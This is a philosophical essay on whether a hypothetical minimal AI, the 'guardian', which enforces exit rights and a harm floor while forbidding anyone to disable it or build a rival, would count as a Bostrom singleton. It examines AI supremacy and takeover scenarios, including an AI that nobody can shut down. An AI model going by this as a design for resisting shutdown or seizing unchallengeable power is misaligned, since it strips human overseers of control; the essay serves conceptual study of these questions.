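# Would a Minimal World-Governing AI Be a Singleton in Bostrom's Sense?

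## Bostrom's definition and the minimal AI it is tested on

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. Writers on humanity's long-term future apply the term to outcomes as different as a democratic world government, a global dictatorship and a world under one dominant AI. It is less clear whether the term also fits a world governed by a minimal AI that nobody can overpower. This AI would ensure only that people can leave the community they live in and that nobody suffers certain grave harms, such as torture or slavery. It would leave everything else to the communities.

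The minimal AI is hard to classify because no state or army could overrule it, yet it would take no part in most of what governments do, from raising money to running schools. Bostrom has worded his definition of a singleton in several ways, and the wording determines which of these facts decides whether the AI qualifies.

### The definition of 2005

Bostrom gives his fullest definition in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a note published in a philosophy journal in 2006, which he describes as a write-up of informal remarks from 2002. He borrows the term from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and uses it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent "any threats (internal or external) to its own existence and supremacy" (the supremacy condition) and exert effective control over "major features of its domain", including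 taxation and the allocation of territory (the control condition).

"Condition" is a stronger word than Bostrom's own. He introduces the two powers with the phrase "Among its powers would be", which could equally introduce a list of requirements or a description of what singletons can generally do. An agency that nobody can challenge but that has no control over taxes or territory fails the definition if both powers are required, but may pass if they are only a general description, because it is still the only agency at the top. Bostrom does not say in the note which reading he intends.

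After giving very different examples of singletons, Bostrom writes that they all share "one essential property", the ability to solve global coordination problems. A coordination problem arises when everyone would do better if all acted together but each has a reason to act alone, as in an arms race, one of the cases he lists. The coordination test is whether an agency has this ability. The ability differs somewhat from the two listed powers, because an agency could be safe from every threat and still be unable to get the rest of the world to cooperate on anything.

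"Highest" also needs a boundary, which Bostrom sets by causal reach. Many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other, but a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilizations within reach. For the same reason, an AI that watched over every community on Earth but let a colony on Mars arm itself freely would not be a singleton, however strong it was on Earth.

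### Earlier and later wordings

In *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, a mailing-list post from his time at the London School of Economics, Bostrom (1998) wrote that he was "still looking for a really good definition" of a singleton. The concept did not imply unity of mind, since a singleton might be one mind or contain a great many independent ones. It had "more to do with global efficiency". As a contrast, he cited the economist Robin Hanson's model of a Darwinian race to colonize space, in which the competitors burn up the common resources they are racing for. Bostrom held that such a world could not be a singleton because it would be wasteful on a global scale. He left open what a singleton would be efficient at, but one example he gave was letting humans and posthumans pursue their own goals without coercion, which is close to the purpose of a minimal AI.

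Bostrom gives the next version of the definition in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He worries that competition among future beings might eliminate consciousness and enjoyment, and argues that only a singleton could prevent this, because it has no outside competitors to penalize it for trying. He describes a singleton as a world order with "only one independent decision-making power" at the highest level, which may be a world government but need not be. (The current text cites works from as late as 2009, so the phrase may have been added after 2004.) He also imagines the winners of some future conflict forming a stable alliance. This would be a global regime able to enforce basic laws on its members, which he calls "a kind of singleton". He adds that, to be sure of lasting, it would have to regulate its internal affairs so that no challenge to its constitution could arise from within.

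Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about what might follow if machines came to exceed human intelligence. Chapter 5 opens with nearly the same definition as in 2005, except that it places the single agency "at the global level" (page 78). Five pages later, Bostrom gives a more abstract definition, on which a singleton is "some form of agency that can solve all major global coordination problems". It could be a democracy, a tyranny, a single dominant AI, a set of worldwide norms with effective enforcement, or even an alien overlord. On page 100, while discussing what a patient civilization could achieve in space, he also describes a singleton as "a sufficiently internally coordinated political structure with no external opponents".

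The change in Bostrom's definition between the 2005 note and the 2014 book matters a good deal for a minimal AI. In the note, all singletons share the ability to solve coordination problems, so the ability is necessary but may not be sufficient. In the book it is the defining characteristic, which suggests that it is also sufficient. The requirement is also stricter, having changed from solving global coordination problems to solving "all major" ones. The defining sentence no longer mentions supremacy, taxation or territory.

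The 2014 sentence probably still implies supremacy, since an agency with a rival of equal strength could hardly solve all major coordination problems when its contest with that rival would be one of them. Taxation and territory are harder to infer. An agency that enforced every treaty the world needed but never collected a tax of its own would still be a singleton by that sentence.

The 2004 wording sets the weakest requirements for the agency of all these wordings. An AI that can overrule everybody and that nobody can overrule is the only independent power at the top, whatever it does or fails to do with its position. Two readers, one starting from the 2004 phrase and the other from the 2014 sentence, can therefore disagree about the same AI without either misreading Bostrom.

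### What the definition does not require

The "single agency at the highest level" in Bostrom's definition need not be a despot. His first example is a democratic world republic, and he allows that a singleton's inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals. He says singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral". The term describes only where power lies, and theories of legitimacy differ on whether anyone has a right to hold that power.

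The agency does not have to be a single mind or even an organization. In the 2005 note, Bostrom includes two cases with no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, those values, together with the people who held them, would be an "agency" in his broad sense. A shared moral code could have the same effect, provided that its followers favoured one another and could detect and punish breaches, so that outsiders found it in their interest to join. Bostrom adds that the code must prescribe enough to produce "effectively coordinated goal-oriented behavior at the level of world society".

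An entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, turns something like this proviso into a general rule that humanity must behave "roughly like a coherent agent" to be a singleton. Bostrom requires less, because he puts the agency at the top of the world order and lets the people beneath it pursue different goals, as the citizens of a liberal democracy do. Thousands of self-governing communities under a minimal AI would not look much like one coherent agent, which might be enough to rule the arrangement out under the EA Forum's wording but not under Bostrom's.

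A singleton also need not actively manage the world, though readers tend to assume that it does. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would micromanage and expand its own powers as large human bureaucracies tend to, and he describes singletons that confine themselves to a few background tasks. *Singleton*, an entry in the community wiki of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, similarly states that diverse forms of organization may exist inside a singleton so long as they keep within strict limits.

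Bostrom's definition does not say that a singleton is permanent, though popular summaries sometimes say that it prevents threats to its supremacy "permanently". LessWrong also leaves that word out. In the note, Bostrom says only that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable", and he ties that possibility to surveillance, mind control and other technologies good enough to stop internal challenges from emerging. In the book he writes of turning a temporary advantage into "a permanent singleton", where "permanent" would be redundant if every singleton were permanent.

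A world could be a singleton for fifty years and then stop being one. The supremacy condition seems to suggest otherwise, since an agency that can prevent any threat would seem to be permanent. But an agency can lose that ability. Its machines wear out, it may choose to step down, or it may meet a new kind of threat next century that it can't prevent, even if it can prevent every threat in this one.

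Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order. Yet in the same note he calls a superintelligent machine "another kind of singleton", and in the book he describes how an AI could "establish itself as a singleton". This looser usage is convenient and mostly harmless. Strictly, though, the world containing the AI may or may not be a singleton, and the AI is the agency that would make it one. The distinction affects whether the agency must be able to protect its own existence or that of the world order. A world order might outlive the particular machine at its head, as a republic outlives its presidents.

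### The guardian

A definite answer needs a definite AI. Call it the guardian. It is hypothetical, and it enforces three rules.

1. Any adult may leave any community.
2. No community may kill, torture or enslave anyone.
3. No one may disable the guardian or build a rival able to disable it.

The freedom in the opening rule is the exit right. The ban on killing, torture and slavery is the harm floor, a fixed minimum that protects both a community's own members and outsiders. The guardian enforces only these rules. It lets a community ban music, take nine tenths of everyone's income or choose its leaders by lot, but if the community locks its gates to stop a woman from leaving, the guardian opens them.

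The guardian also levies no tax and draws no borders. This makes it a useful test, because Bostrom mentions both taxation and territory in the control condition. The guardian has the power that the supremacy condition requires, but it does not exercise the control that the control condition describes. An AI that taxed everyone and redrew borders would rule a singleton under any of Bostrom's wordings, while an AI that a coalition of states could switch off would not rule one under any of them.

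The ban on disabling or outmatching the guardian is not part of the basic idea of exit rights and harm floors. One can believe that everybody should be free to leave and that nobody should suffer torture without believing that one enforcer must be unchallengeable for ever. People today hold the former belief and rely on a patchwork of states, courts and treaties. The ban is added because without it the guarantees would last only until somebody built a stronger machine and preferred different guarantees. But it also means that the guardian meets the supremacy condition more or less by stipulation, so anyone who concludes from the guardian's supremacy that its world is a singleton is relying on that ban. The exit right and the harm floor alone would not support the conclusion.

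Readers of Bostrom have discussed roughly similar AIs. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Sebastian Hagen described a singleton that stays in ultimate control to enforce a few invariants, such as "no murder" and "no extensive torture". In his view, being a singleton depends on having and keeping ultimate power, however little the agent uses it, and some singletons would interfere little with the rest of society. Another commenter in the thread proposed a different narrow design, a singleton that could hold evolutionary pressures in check and do nothing else. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that a "singleton" with such limited capacity would not be very important, and that he was not even sure what it would mean.

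These remarks conflict less than they seem to, because Hagen had in mind an agent with vast power and modest aims, while Christiano doubted a design with modest abilities.

### Limited by goals and limited by means

The guardian, too, could be minimal for either reason. It may be limited by its goals, able to do far more than its mandate but unwilling to, or by its means, lacking the equipment or capability to do more. People inside a community could not ordinarily tell which, since in both cases they can leave and the guardian does not tax them. The difference would show if the guardian's goals changed overnight. A guardian limited by goals could be collecting taxes within the week, whereas one limited by means would still have only its sensors, its transport and enough force to stop killings and protect itself, with no way to assess anyone's income.

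In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly divides the ways of keeping a powerful AI safe into capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits what the system can do, for instance by confining it or stunting its internal capacities, and produces a guardian limited by means. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals and produces a guardian limited by goals.

Whether a guardian is limited by its goals or by its means matters because Bostrom states his tests in terms of ability. The agency must be able to prevent threats, exert control and solve coordination problems, but he does not say that it must do these things. On a literal reading, a guardian limited by its goals can meet the control condition without ever levying a tax, as long as it could levy one, while a guardian limited by its means may fail. At the end of his sixth chapter, Bostrom notes that "could" is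 different from "would" and that somebody might have great powers and choose not to use them.

But Bostrom's account of the early nuclear era implies that a power does not make the world a singleton merely by being able to become supreme. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had, or been in a position to achieve, a decisive military advantage. In theory, it could have used its monopoly to create a singleton by threatening or carrying out a first strike on any country that tried to build a bomb. A milder plan was to negotiate for a United Nations that had no vetoes, held a nuclear monopoly, and had a mandate to stop any country from acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States carried neither plan through. Its 1946 proposal for international control of nuclear technology, the Baruch plan, failed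 when Stalin rejected it.

The guardian differs because it does use its strength against rivals, though it leaves unused its power to tax, allocate land and direct people's lives in general. The American case shows that supremacy has to be more than a possibility, but not that control has to be exercised, so a reader who wants to deny that the guardian's world is a singleton needs another argument that unused control is not control. The milder route is also suggestive, since the imagined United Nations, like the guardian, has a mandate to keep anyone from acquiring the means to challenge it. But Bostrom calls it "a strong international government", so he may have pictured a wider remit than the nuclear one.

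A guardian limited by means might also not stay that way. Bostrom argues that when a superintelligence has no competitors, its starting capabilities matter little above a certain minimum, because it can plan how to develop whatever it lacks. If he is right, a guardian able to suppress every rival on Earth could in time acquire the means to collect taxes too. If only its goals kept it from doing so, it was limited by goals all along. To remain limited by means, it would need a limit it could not remove, for example because people controlled the factories that make its parts. Those people would then have power over the guardian, which is hard to reconcile with a rule forbidding anyone to disable it.

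## The case that the minimal AI makes the world a singleton

The case for calling the guardian's world a singleton rests on the fact that the guardian, although it does little, must be stronger than everyone else to do it reliably.

1. The guardian guarantees the exit right and the harm floor against every community, whether the communities act alone or together.
2. It can guarantee them only if it can defeat any coalition of communities.
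3. An agency that can defeat any coalition can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, so the guardian meets the supremacy condition.
4. An agency that can defeat any coalition could also impose taxes or move borders. The control condition asks only for the ability to do such things, so the guardian meets that condition too.
5. No other agency stands above the guardian or level with it.
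6. The guardian is therefore the single decision-making agency at the highest level, and its world is a singleton.

### What a guarantee requires

Suppose the world has ten communities, each with a strength of 1. When communities fight together, their strengths add up, and the stronger side wins. A guardian of strength 3 can stop any one community, or any two that help each other, from locking members in. Three would fight it to a draw, and four would beat it. Ten communities can form 1,023 different coalitions, counting single communities, and this guardian can defeat only 55 of them. If a community has three loyal allies, the guardian can't guarantee that its members can leave, and anyone who tries can only hope that the allies stay out of it.

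A guardian of strength 11 can defeat all 1,023. The largest coalition contains all ten communities and has a strength of 10, so a guardian that can defeat that one can defeat the others. In general, if the communities have strengths s₁ to sₙ and the guardian has strength g, the guarantee holds against every coalition exactly when

g > s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ.

Only one agency can be in this position, because two agencies that were each stronger than everyone else combined would each have to be stronger than the other. Bostrom makes a similar point in *Superintelligence* about what he calls superpowers, such as one in technology research. A machine has a superpower only if its capabilities in that area substantially exceed those of the rest of civilization combined, so no two machines can have the same one at once. This supports step 5 in terms of force, but people who can amend or stop the guardian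 might have higher authority without being stronger.

The strengths would change over time. If the communities grew by 5 per cent a year and the guardian stayed at 11, their combined strength would pass 11 after two years, and the guarantee would lapse without anyone attacking the guardian. A single community could end the guarantee sooner by building a machine that raised its strength from 1 to 3, because the total would then be 12. To keep its guarantee, the guardian must either outgrow all the communities combined or stop them from catching up.

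A guardian could ban rivals, or it could let people build whatever they liked and rely on growth to stay stronger than all its rivals combined. It would be supreme either way. Any lasting guarantee therefore requires the ban or something with the same effect, even though the basic idea of exit rights and harm floors doesn't include it.

One might object that most of the 1,023 coalitions would never form. Bostrom gives several reasons why cooperation fails even when everyone would gain from it. The parties may be unable to check whether the others are cheating, or may disagree about how to divide the gains. Conspirators also have to worry that once they have seized power, a smaller group among them will push out the rest. A guardian of strength 3 might last for centuries if these problems kept coalitions from forming against it.

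But its guarantee would last only as long as the communities kept quarrelling, and Bostrom thinks advanced AI might make agreements much easier to monitor and enforce. If the guardian kept the communities divided on purpose, it would be meddling in their politics, which its mandate does not allow.

A better objection is that "guarantee" often means something weaker. Governments guarantee rights to their citizens, although few governments could survive an uprising of the whole population. They mean that they are committed to protecting those rights and have enough force for the cases they expect. If the minimal AI makes only that kind of guarantee, step 2 is false. An AI of strength 5 could keep its guarantee most of the time, but it would have to bargain with large alliances, and its world might well have no single agency at the top. The argument therefore applies to the guardian, which nobody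 can overpower, but not to every AI built to protect exit and prevent harm.

Bostrom reasons much as in steps 1 to 3 about treaties between rival powers in a world that already has advanced AI. If the powers could not trust each other to comply, they might set up an independent agency with the police or military strength to enforce the treaty, even against several signatories. He writes that if the treaty concerned the vital security interests of rival states, the agency "would in effect need to constitute a singleton". He likens it to a Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful sovereign.

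The agency's only job is to enforce what the parties agreed. Bostrom infers from the strength this job requires that the agency must be a singleton, without asking whether it would also collect taxes. The same inference should apply to the guardian, because it forbids every state to build a machine that could defeat it, and this ban surely concerns the states' vital security interests.

### From strength to supremacy and control

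A guardian that can defeat coalitions in battle might still fail to prevent every threat, because a community could bribe an engineer, corrupt the guardian's software or feed its sensors false information. But a guardian vulnerable to such methods could not guarantee anything, so step 2 has to cover them as well.

In his 2005 note, Bostrom says that a friendly superintelligent machine could be a singleton if it were so powerful that nobody could "threaten its existence or thwart its plans". The guardian plans only to enforce its three rules, so if nobody can thwart its plans, people have their guarantee. Bostrom doesn't mention taxes or territory in that sentence, but he does specify that the machine is superintelligent, and he may have assumed that it could do much more than defend itself.

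Step 4 needs a little more than force, because a tax also needs somebody to assess and collect it. The guardian could leave that work to others. It could order each community to hand over a tenth of what it produces, let the community's own officials decide who pays, and use force only if the payment failed to arrive. It could move a border by announcing a new line and stopping anyone who tried to police the old one. (A guardian limited by means might find even this beyond it.)

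Force of this kind can serve different purposes. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom quotes the researcher Carl Shulman on a state that staffs its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies of one loyal digital mind. Shulman writes that the state could use this capability to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or to create permanent totalitarianism.

If unused abilities count, the guardian probably passes the coordination test too. It already prevents the most dangerous arms races by banning rivals. It could also set rules for a race to colonize space, another problem on Bostrom's list, and no group of colonists could defy it.

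### Bostrom's unobtrusive singletons

In three places, written over a span of sixteen years, Bostrom describes singletons that do very little. In the 2005 note, he writes that if a singleton is a superintelligent machine, the people living under it might hardly notice it from day to day. It could act merely as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", for example to guarantee security or carry out other minimal tasks of government. The guardian fits this description well, because someone who never tried to leave home and whose community never threatened anyone could live a whole life without encountering it.

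Bostrom's note also allows a singleton to contain the kind of variety that would exist under the guardian. He worries that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. In a divided world, a failing state may lose people to emigration or be influenced by more successful neighbours, and a bad singleton would remove these safeguards. He suggests that a good singleton might reduce the danger by deliberately maintaining different societies within itself. The guardian would preserve some of the safeguards of a divided world, since people could leave a failing community for a better one.

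The earliest example is the goal of freedom from coercion, which Bostrom mentioned in 1998. This goal is more demanding than the guardian's mandate. The guardian lets a community ban music and punish members who play it, provided they may leave and the punishment stays above the harm floor, whereas a singleton opposed to all coercion would presumably intervene. Even if the more intrusive of the two can be a singleton, the guardian may not be one. The example is also weaker evidence because Bostrom had not yet written down the two powers.

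Bostrom comes closest to describing the minimal AI in an endnote to the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, where he imagines a singleton that "voluntarily imposes very strict limitations on its own exercise of power". It might only enforce certain international treaty rules, or libertarian principles, which forbid using force against others and otherwise leave people mostly free. He adds that a singleton could be more like an extra law of nature than "a yelling despot".

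All these passages describe how something that is already a singleton might behave. They show that a singleton can do very little, but not that an AI is a singleton because it does these few things. For example, a small police force that enforced libertarian principles in one valley would not be a singleton. The argument also needs the premise that the AI is strong enough, and steps 1 to 3 supply that premise. The passages do help with step 4, since Bostrom would hardly describe a singleton that limits its "exercise of power" if he thought that power existed only while an agency was exercising it.

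### Whether an AI that never wants to tax is able to tax

Step 4 is the weakest because it depends on what "ability" means. A guardian might have everything it needs to tax the whole world, but have goals that rule out taxation so firmly that it will never try. It isn't obvious that such a guardian is able to tax. Philosophers have debated the same question about people, mostly because it bears on free will.

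The best-known answer is the conditional analysis, according to which someone is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. The entry on abilities in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a version of this idea to David Hume, who thought of liberty as the power to move if we choose to move and to stay still if we choose to stay still. Hume thought everyone has this liberty except prisoners in chains. The guardian is not restrained in this way, and it would succeed if it tried to collect a tax, so by the conditional analysis it is able to tax.

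Keith Lehrer published a well-known objection in 1968. He imagined being offered a bowl of sweets containing small red sugar balls, to which he had a pathological aversion. He would have taken one if he had chosen to, but he could not bring himself to choose it, so he was "utterly unable to touch one". He meets the condition for being able to take the sweet, yet he seems unable to take it. The guardian is in a similar position, because it would succeed if it tried to tax, but its own nature prevents it from trying.

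Some philosophers reply that there are two kinds of ability, and that the conditional analysis correctly describes one of them. This is non-psychological ability, which depends on a person's body, equipment and surroundings. Psychological ability also requires that the person be capable of making the attempt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that our ordinary notion of ability seems to involve both, so the conditional analysis still fails to capture it. The guardian has the non-psychological ability to tax but not the psychological one, so we need to work out which kind Bostrom's definition requires.

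Philosophers have also tried to repair the conditional analysis so that it gives the right answer about the sweets. Donald Davidson replaced trying with having desires and beliefs that would make the action reasonable. But Lehrer's character cannot have the desire, just as the guardian cannot want the revenue. In 2017, Matthew Mandelkern and two colleagues proposed that someone can do a thing if some "practically available" action would bring it about when tried. If the guardian sent every community a bill, the money would arrive. But we would still have to decide whether sending a bill is practically available to an AI that cannot want to send one, which is the original question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Mandelkern and his colleagues do not explain what makes an action available.

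A third approach treats abilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. Its proponents hold that to be able to do something is to be disposed to do it when one tries. A glass is fragile even if it stays wrapped in a box for its whole existence, and the guardian might likewise be able to tax even if nothing ever led it to try. But Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that this approach shares some of the problems of the conditional analysis. The comparison with glass does not obviously help with Lehrer's case, because his character may also be disposed to take a red sweet when he tries.

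Christopher Peacocke's proposal has the most interesting consequence for the guardian. The 2020 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains that Peacocke keeps the conditional analysis but adds that the possibility of the person trying must be "close". A possibility is distant if we can reasonably rely on its not happening. For example, the possibility of poisonous fumes getting into a railway carriage is distant if the carriage is properly sealed, but close if only a lucky arrangement of luggage is blocking them.

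On this view, the guardian would be unable to tax if its builders had fixed its goals so securely that everyone could rely on it never to tax, but an otherwise identical machine with unstable goals would be able to. People would have more reason to fear the unstable machine, and Peacocke's condition reflects that difference. But the condition seems a poor guide to whether an agency is at the top of the world order, because both machines would have the same forces and could defeat the same coalitions.

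The proposal also has trouble with temporary aversions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone whose aversion to red sweets is a passing mood that could lift at any moment. The possibility that she will try to take one is close, but while the mood lasts she is as unable to do so as Lehrer was.

The conditional analysis can also be too strict. A good golfer who misses an easy putt tried and failed, though she surely has the ability to make such putts. One reply distinguishes general from specific ability. A trained tennis player miles from a court has the general ability to serve, and she gains the specific ability when she stands at the line with a racket and a ball. The guardian likewise has the general ability to tax before it has drawn up a bill. And if it once arrived too late to stop a killing, that alone would not show that it was unable to prevent killings. A single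 failure matters more for supremacy, because one successful attack might leave no guardian to try again.

### Which kind of ability Bostrom needs

The non-psychological reading fits Bostrom's examples better, most clearly the treaty enforcer. He suggests that the parties could trust the enforcement agency if they jointly oversaw its design and had good enough techniques of motivation selection. They would want an agency with no inclination to go beyond the treaty. Bostrom nevertheless says that the agency would in effect have to be a singleton. If control required the capacity to want to go beyond the treaty, designing the agency well would count against its being a singleton.

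This reading also fits the distinction Bostrom draws in *Superintelligence* between what an agency could do and what it would do. He argues there that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. He could not draw this distinction if an agency's abilities shrank to fit its goals.

The word "voluntarily" in the endnote is some evidence for the other side. Lehrer's character does not voluntarily leave the red sweets alone, and perhaps Bostrom was imagining a singleton that had chosen its limits and could lift them. The guardian did not choose its limits and cannot want to lift them. But the treaty enforcer did not choose its limits either, since its designers would have chosen its motives.

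The American nuclear monopoly did not make the world a singleton, and the non-psychological reading is consistent with this. Supremacy has to be actual, and the United States had not achieved it. The guardian is already supreme, so its unused abilities affect only how much control it has.

A reader who insists on psychological ability can still accept steps 1 to 3, because the guardian is equipped and inclined to defend itself. They would reject only step 4, and would then have to show that a singleton must meet the control condition. Bostrom's 2004 wording requires only a single independent decision-making power at the highest level, so under that wording the guardian would not need the ability to tax.

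## The case that it does too little to count

Someone could accept that nobody can overpower the guardian but argue that it governs too little for its world to be a singleton. Nobody seems to have defended this view in print. Christiano's doubt about singletons with limited capacity and a remark in a 2008 comment thread come close, but neither writer develops the idea into an argument. Most of the material for such an argument is in Bostrom's own writings.

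### Taxes and territory

The guardian neither collects taxes nor allocates territory, and these are the only features that Bostrom names in the control condition. They are sensible choices, because whoever collects the taxes largely decides what a society does together, and whoever allocates the land decides who can do it where.

Suppose a hundred settlers move into an empty valley that a larger community next door also wants. The neighbours drive them out with tear gas and fence the valley off. They have not killed, tortured or enslaved anyone, or stopped anyone from leaving, so the guardian does nothing. The valley goes to whichever community is better at non-lethal force.

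A defender of the guardian's status can point out that it controls other major features of the world. It decides which weapons communities may build and whether people may move between communities, and few things matter more to a state. "Including" often introduces examples, so an agency might control enough to qualify without controlling taxes or land. But the word can also mean that Bostrom requires control of both. A reader who takes it that way will say that the guardian can veto a few things but doesn't govern any of them.

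### Four coordination problems

The coordination test supports the negative case more strongly, because Bostrom lists the problems he has in mind. In his 2005 note, he names four that a world with many independent powers at the top might be unable to solve.

| Problem | What the guardian prevents | What it permits | Do its rules solve the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous arms races | Killing, and machines able to disable the guardian | Spending on lesser weapons | Mostly |
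| A race to colonise space | Colonies strong enough to defeat the guardian | A scramble that burns up unowned resources | No |
| Extreme inequality | Killing, torture or enslavement by whoever has the best technology | Seizure of nearly all the world's resources | In part |
| Harmful evolutionary competition | Killing or enslavement of the less competitive | Their gradual displacement by more productive beings | No |

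The guardian does best at limiting arms races, which Bostrom notes are costly even when they do not lead to war. A missile loses most of its value when its owner can never use it to kill anyone, though communities might still spend heavily on sabotage or tear gas.

Bostrom worries about inequality because a state, a small group or one person might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take enormous amounts of resources. The guardian would stop the worst of the harm, but it would not stop a firm that invented cheap robot labour from buying all the farmland and charging everyone else rent. The tenants could leave, but the firm would also own the land they moved to. Bostrom adds that a singleton created in advance could have shared the benefits more fairly. Doing so would probably require something like a tax.

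The exit right might even speed up a race into space, since the guardian would let colonists leave when their own community wanted them to wait. The guardian also runs no central system of property rights for selling off the universe. In *Singletons Rule OK* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that without such a system, agents would race to burn up the cosmic commons.

Such a race was also the wasteful case that Bostrom ruled out in his 1998 mailing-list post. The guardian's defenders could reply that he left a singleton's goals open, and that a race to the stars wastes nothing the guardian was built to care about. But by that standard, no race would be wasteful under an agency that didn't mind it, and Bostrom called Hanson's race wasteful without referring to anyone's goals.

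### What it takes to steer evolution

The evolutionary problem is the most damaging to the guardian, because Bostrom has argued in detail about what a solution requires. In one scenario from his 2004 paper, people who have copied their minds into computers hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, until nothing conscious is left. In another, the workers remain conscious but do nothing except repetitive drudgery. Bostrom calls those who keep both consciousness and a life outside work "eudaemonic" agents. They are less productive than their rivals, so competition tends to displace them. He claims only that nobody has good reason to be confident that this won't happen.

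Rivals can displace eudaemonic agents without violence. Suppose the eudaemonic agents start with 99 per cent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 2 per cent a year while their rivals' grows by 5 per cent. The two groups are equally wealthy after about 159 years. After 317 years, the eudaemonic agents hold only 1 per cent, although they are more than 500 times richer than when they started. Bostrom would still call this outcome a disaster, even though nobody has broken the guardian's rules, because the rivals have used up resources that could have supported better lives.

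Bostrom considers two remedies. He rejects the first, which is to prevent the rivals from ever arising. Some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and keeping new competitors from emerging might require a completely static society. The second is to change what competition rewards. A ban on outsourcing one's thinking would do this crudely and with major drawbacks, so he prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. He later suggests separate tax codes for the two kinds of agent, perhaps combined with a ban on creating the most dangerous types.

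In the example above, a yearly levy of just under 3 per cent on the rivals' wealth would keep the shares steady, but only if every community charged it. Bostrom argues that a local power can't solve the problem alone, because if it favours eudaemonic lives at the expense of output, it falls behind powers that care only about output, and the same selection starts again between the powers.

The guardian's world has many local powers, and the exit right makes it harder for any of them to impose the levy. If one community imposed it, its richest and fastest-growing members could leave for a community without one, and the guardian would guarantee their passage.

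Free markets would not do the guardian's work for it either. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that they would protect eudaemonic agents.

- Their rivals might become powerful enough to rob them, directly or by influencing governments.
- Their own values, or their descendants' values, might change.
- Everyone might want such agents to survive but leave it to others to pay.

The guardian removes none of these difficulties. It does not even protect property, because theft does not breach the harm floor.

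Bostrom offers the tax codes only as an example, so his argument does not show that a singleton must levy taxes. His conclusion lists other methods, such as limiting what non-eudaemonic entities may own or prohibiting agents with values hostile to humans. But the guardian does not use these methods either. Its ban on rivals applies only to machines that could disable the guardian.

If the guardian ignored the fastest-growing communities, they might also outgrow and threaten it one day. It could cap their growth to stay ahead, but it would then be controlling something at least as important as taxes.

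### Whether three prohibitions are enough

Bostrom counts a shared moral code as a singleton only if it is "sufficiently prescriptive" to coordinate world society towards goals. As a moral code, the guardian's three rules would prescribe very little, because they are almost entirely prohibitions.

A prohibition can coordinate people if it leaves them few alternatives. A law against driving on the right, for example, puts all traffic on the left. But the guardian's rules leave so many alternatives that two communities could obey them perfectly and have almost nothing else in common. The ban on rivals comes closest to what Bostrom asks for, because all the communities refrain from something each might want to do alone, and all are safer as a result. But the ban coordinates them in pursuing only one goal, and a world society might need more than one.

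The comments on Yudkowsky's post show why Bostrom needs such a proviso. One commenter, Russell, argued that people could stop atrocities without a central power. If a serial killer filled a private solar system with torture victims, a hundred neighbours could aim enormous lasers at him and force him to stop. Carl pointed out that one of Bostrom's examples of a singleton is a shared moral code with provisions for its own defence. Russell replied that if the word was that broad, "we are already in a singleton".

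Russell was criticizing the definition and took no position on minimal AIs. But almost every country today forbids murder and slavery, so Bostrom needs a way to deny that these shared prohibitions already make the world a singleton. If he says that they prescribe too little, then the guardian's rules probably prescribe too little as well, because they forbid much the same things.

He could say instead that today's prohibitions are badly enforced, an objection that would not apply to the guardian. Comparing two worlds sets enforcement aside. In one, neighbours police the guardian's three rules so reliably that nobody breaks them. In the other, the guardian does the policing. People behave identically in both. Under Bostrom's proviso, the neighbours' code seems too limited to make their world a singleton. If the guardian's world is still a singleton, the reason must be something other than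 how people behave.

One possible reason is that the guardian has the strength to impose a solution if a new problem appears, while the neighbours would have to start negotiating. The guardian is also an agent with goals. A code has no goals apart from what it gets its followers to do, so it makes sense for Bostrom to require more of a code's content than of a machine's.

### Behaving like one agent

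The EA Forum entry requires humanity to behave "roughly like a coherent agent," which would exclude the guardian's world more directly. Pablo (2022), who revised the entry, supports this requirement by citing page 83 of *Superintelligence* and a page of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk. Bostrom does not use that phrase on page 83, and his own wording requires less.

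Humanity could fall short if, for example, one community paid to seed clouds while its neighbour paid to disperse them. A person who paid for both would be acting incoherently, and under the guardian nobody would be responsible for preventing such waste. This might not matter much by itself, since governments sometimes subsidise tobacco farmers while campaigning against smoking, and the word "roughly" allows some inconsistency.

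Cases where humanity has to make a decision are harder. Suppose a distant civilization offered to trade technology for the right to mine the asteroids. A world government could accept or refuse on everyone's behalf, just as a state can sign a treaty that many of its citizens dislike. The guardian would repel an invasion, but its rules give it no authority to answer an offer, so each of the thousands of communities would answer for itself. Humanity would resemble one agent only when somebody attacked the guardian, which seems too little for Pablo's requirement.

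### The reply from ability

Most of these objections concern what the guardian does, while Bostrom's tests concern what an agency can do. If a guardian limited by its goals can do things those goals will never lead it to do, then it could charge the 3 per cent levy, ration the colonisation of space and break up the firm that owns the farmland. Leaving these problems alone does not show that it is unable to solve them.

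Bostrom's 2004 paper supports this reply. It argues that only a singleton could control evolution, but adds that a singleton might be "a rather minimalist structure" that hardly disrupts its inhabitants' lives. It need not forbid experiments, because it could still intervene if a development turned malignant. However, Bostrom describes this intervention as a way to protect the singleton's constitution, and the guardian's constitution consists of three rules. The guardian would let eudaemonic agents die out as long as nobody killed or enslaved them and their rivals did not threaten the guardian.

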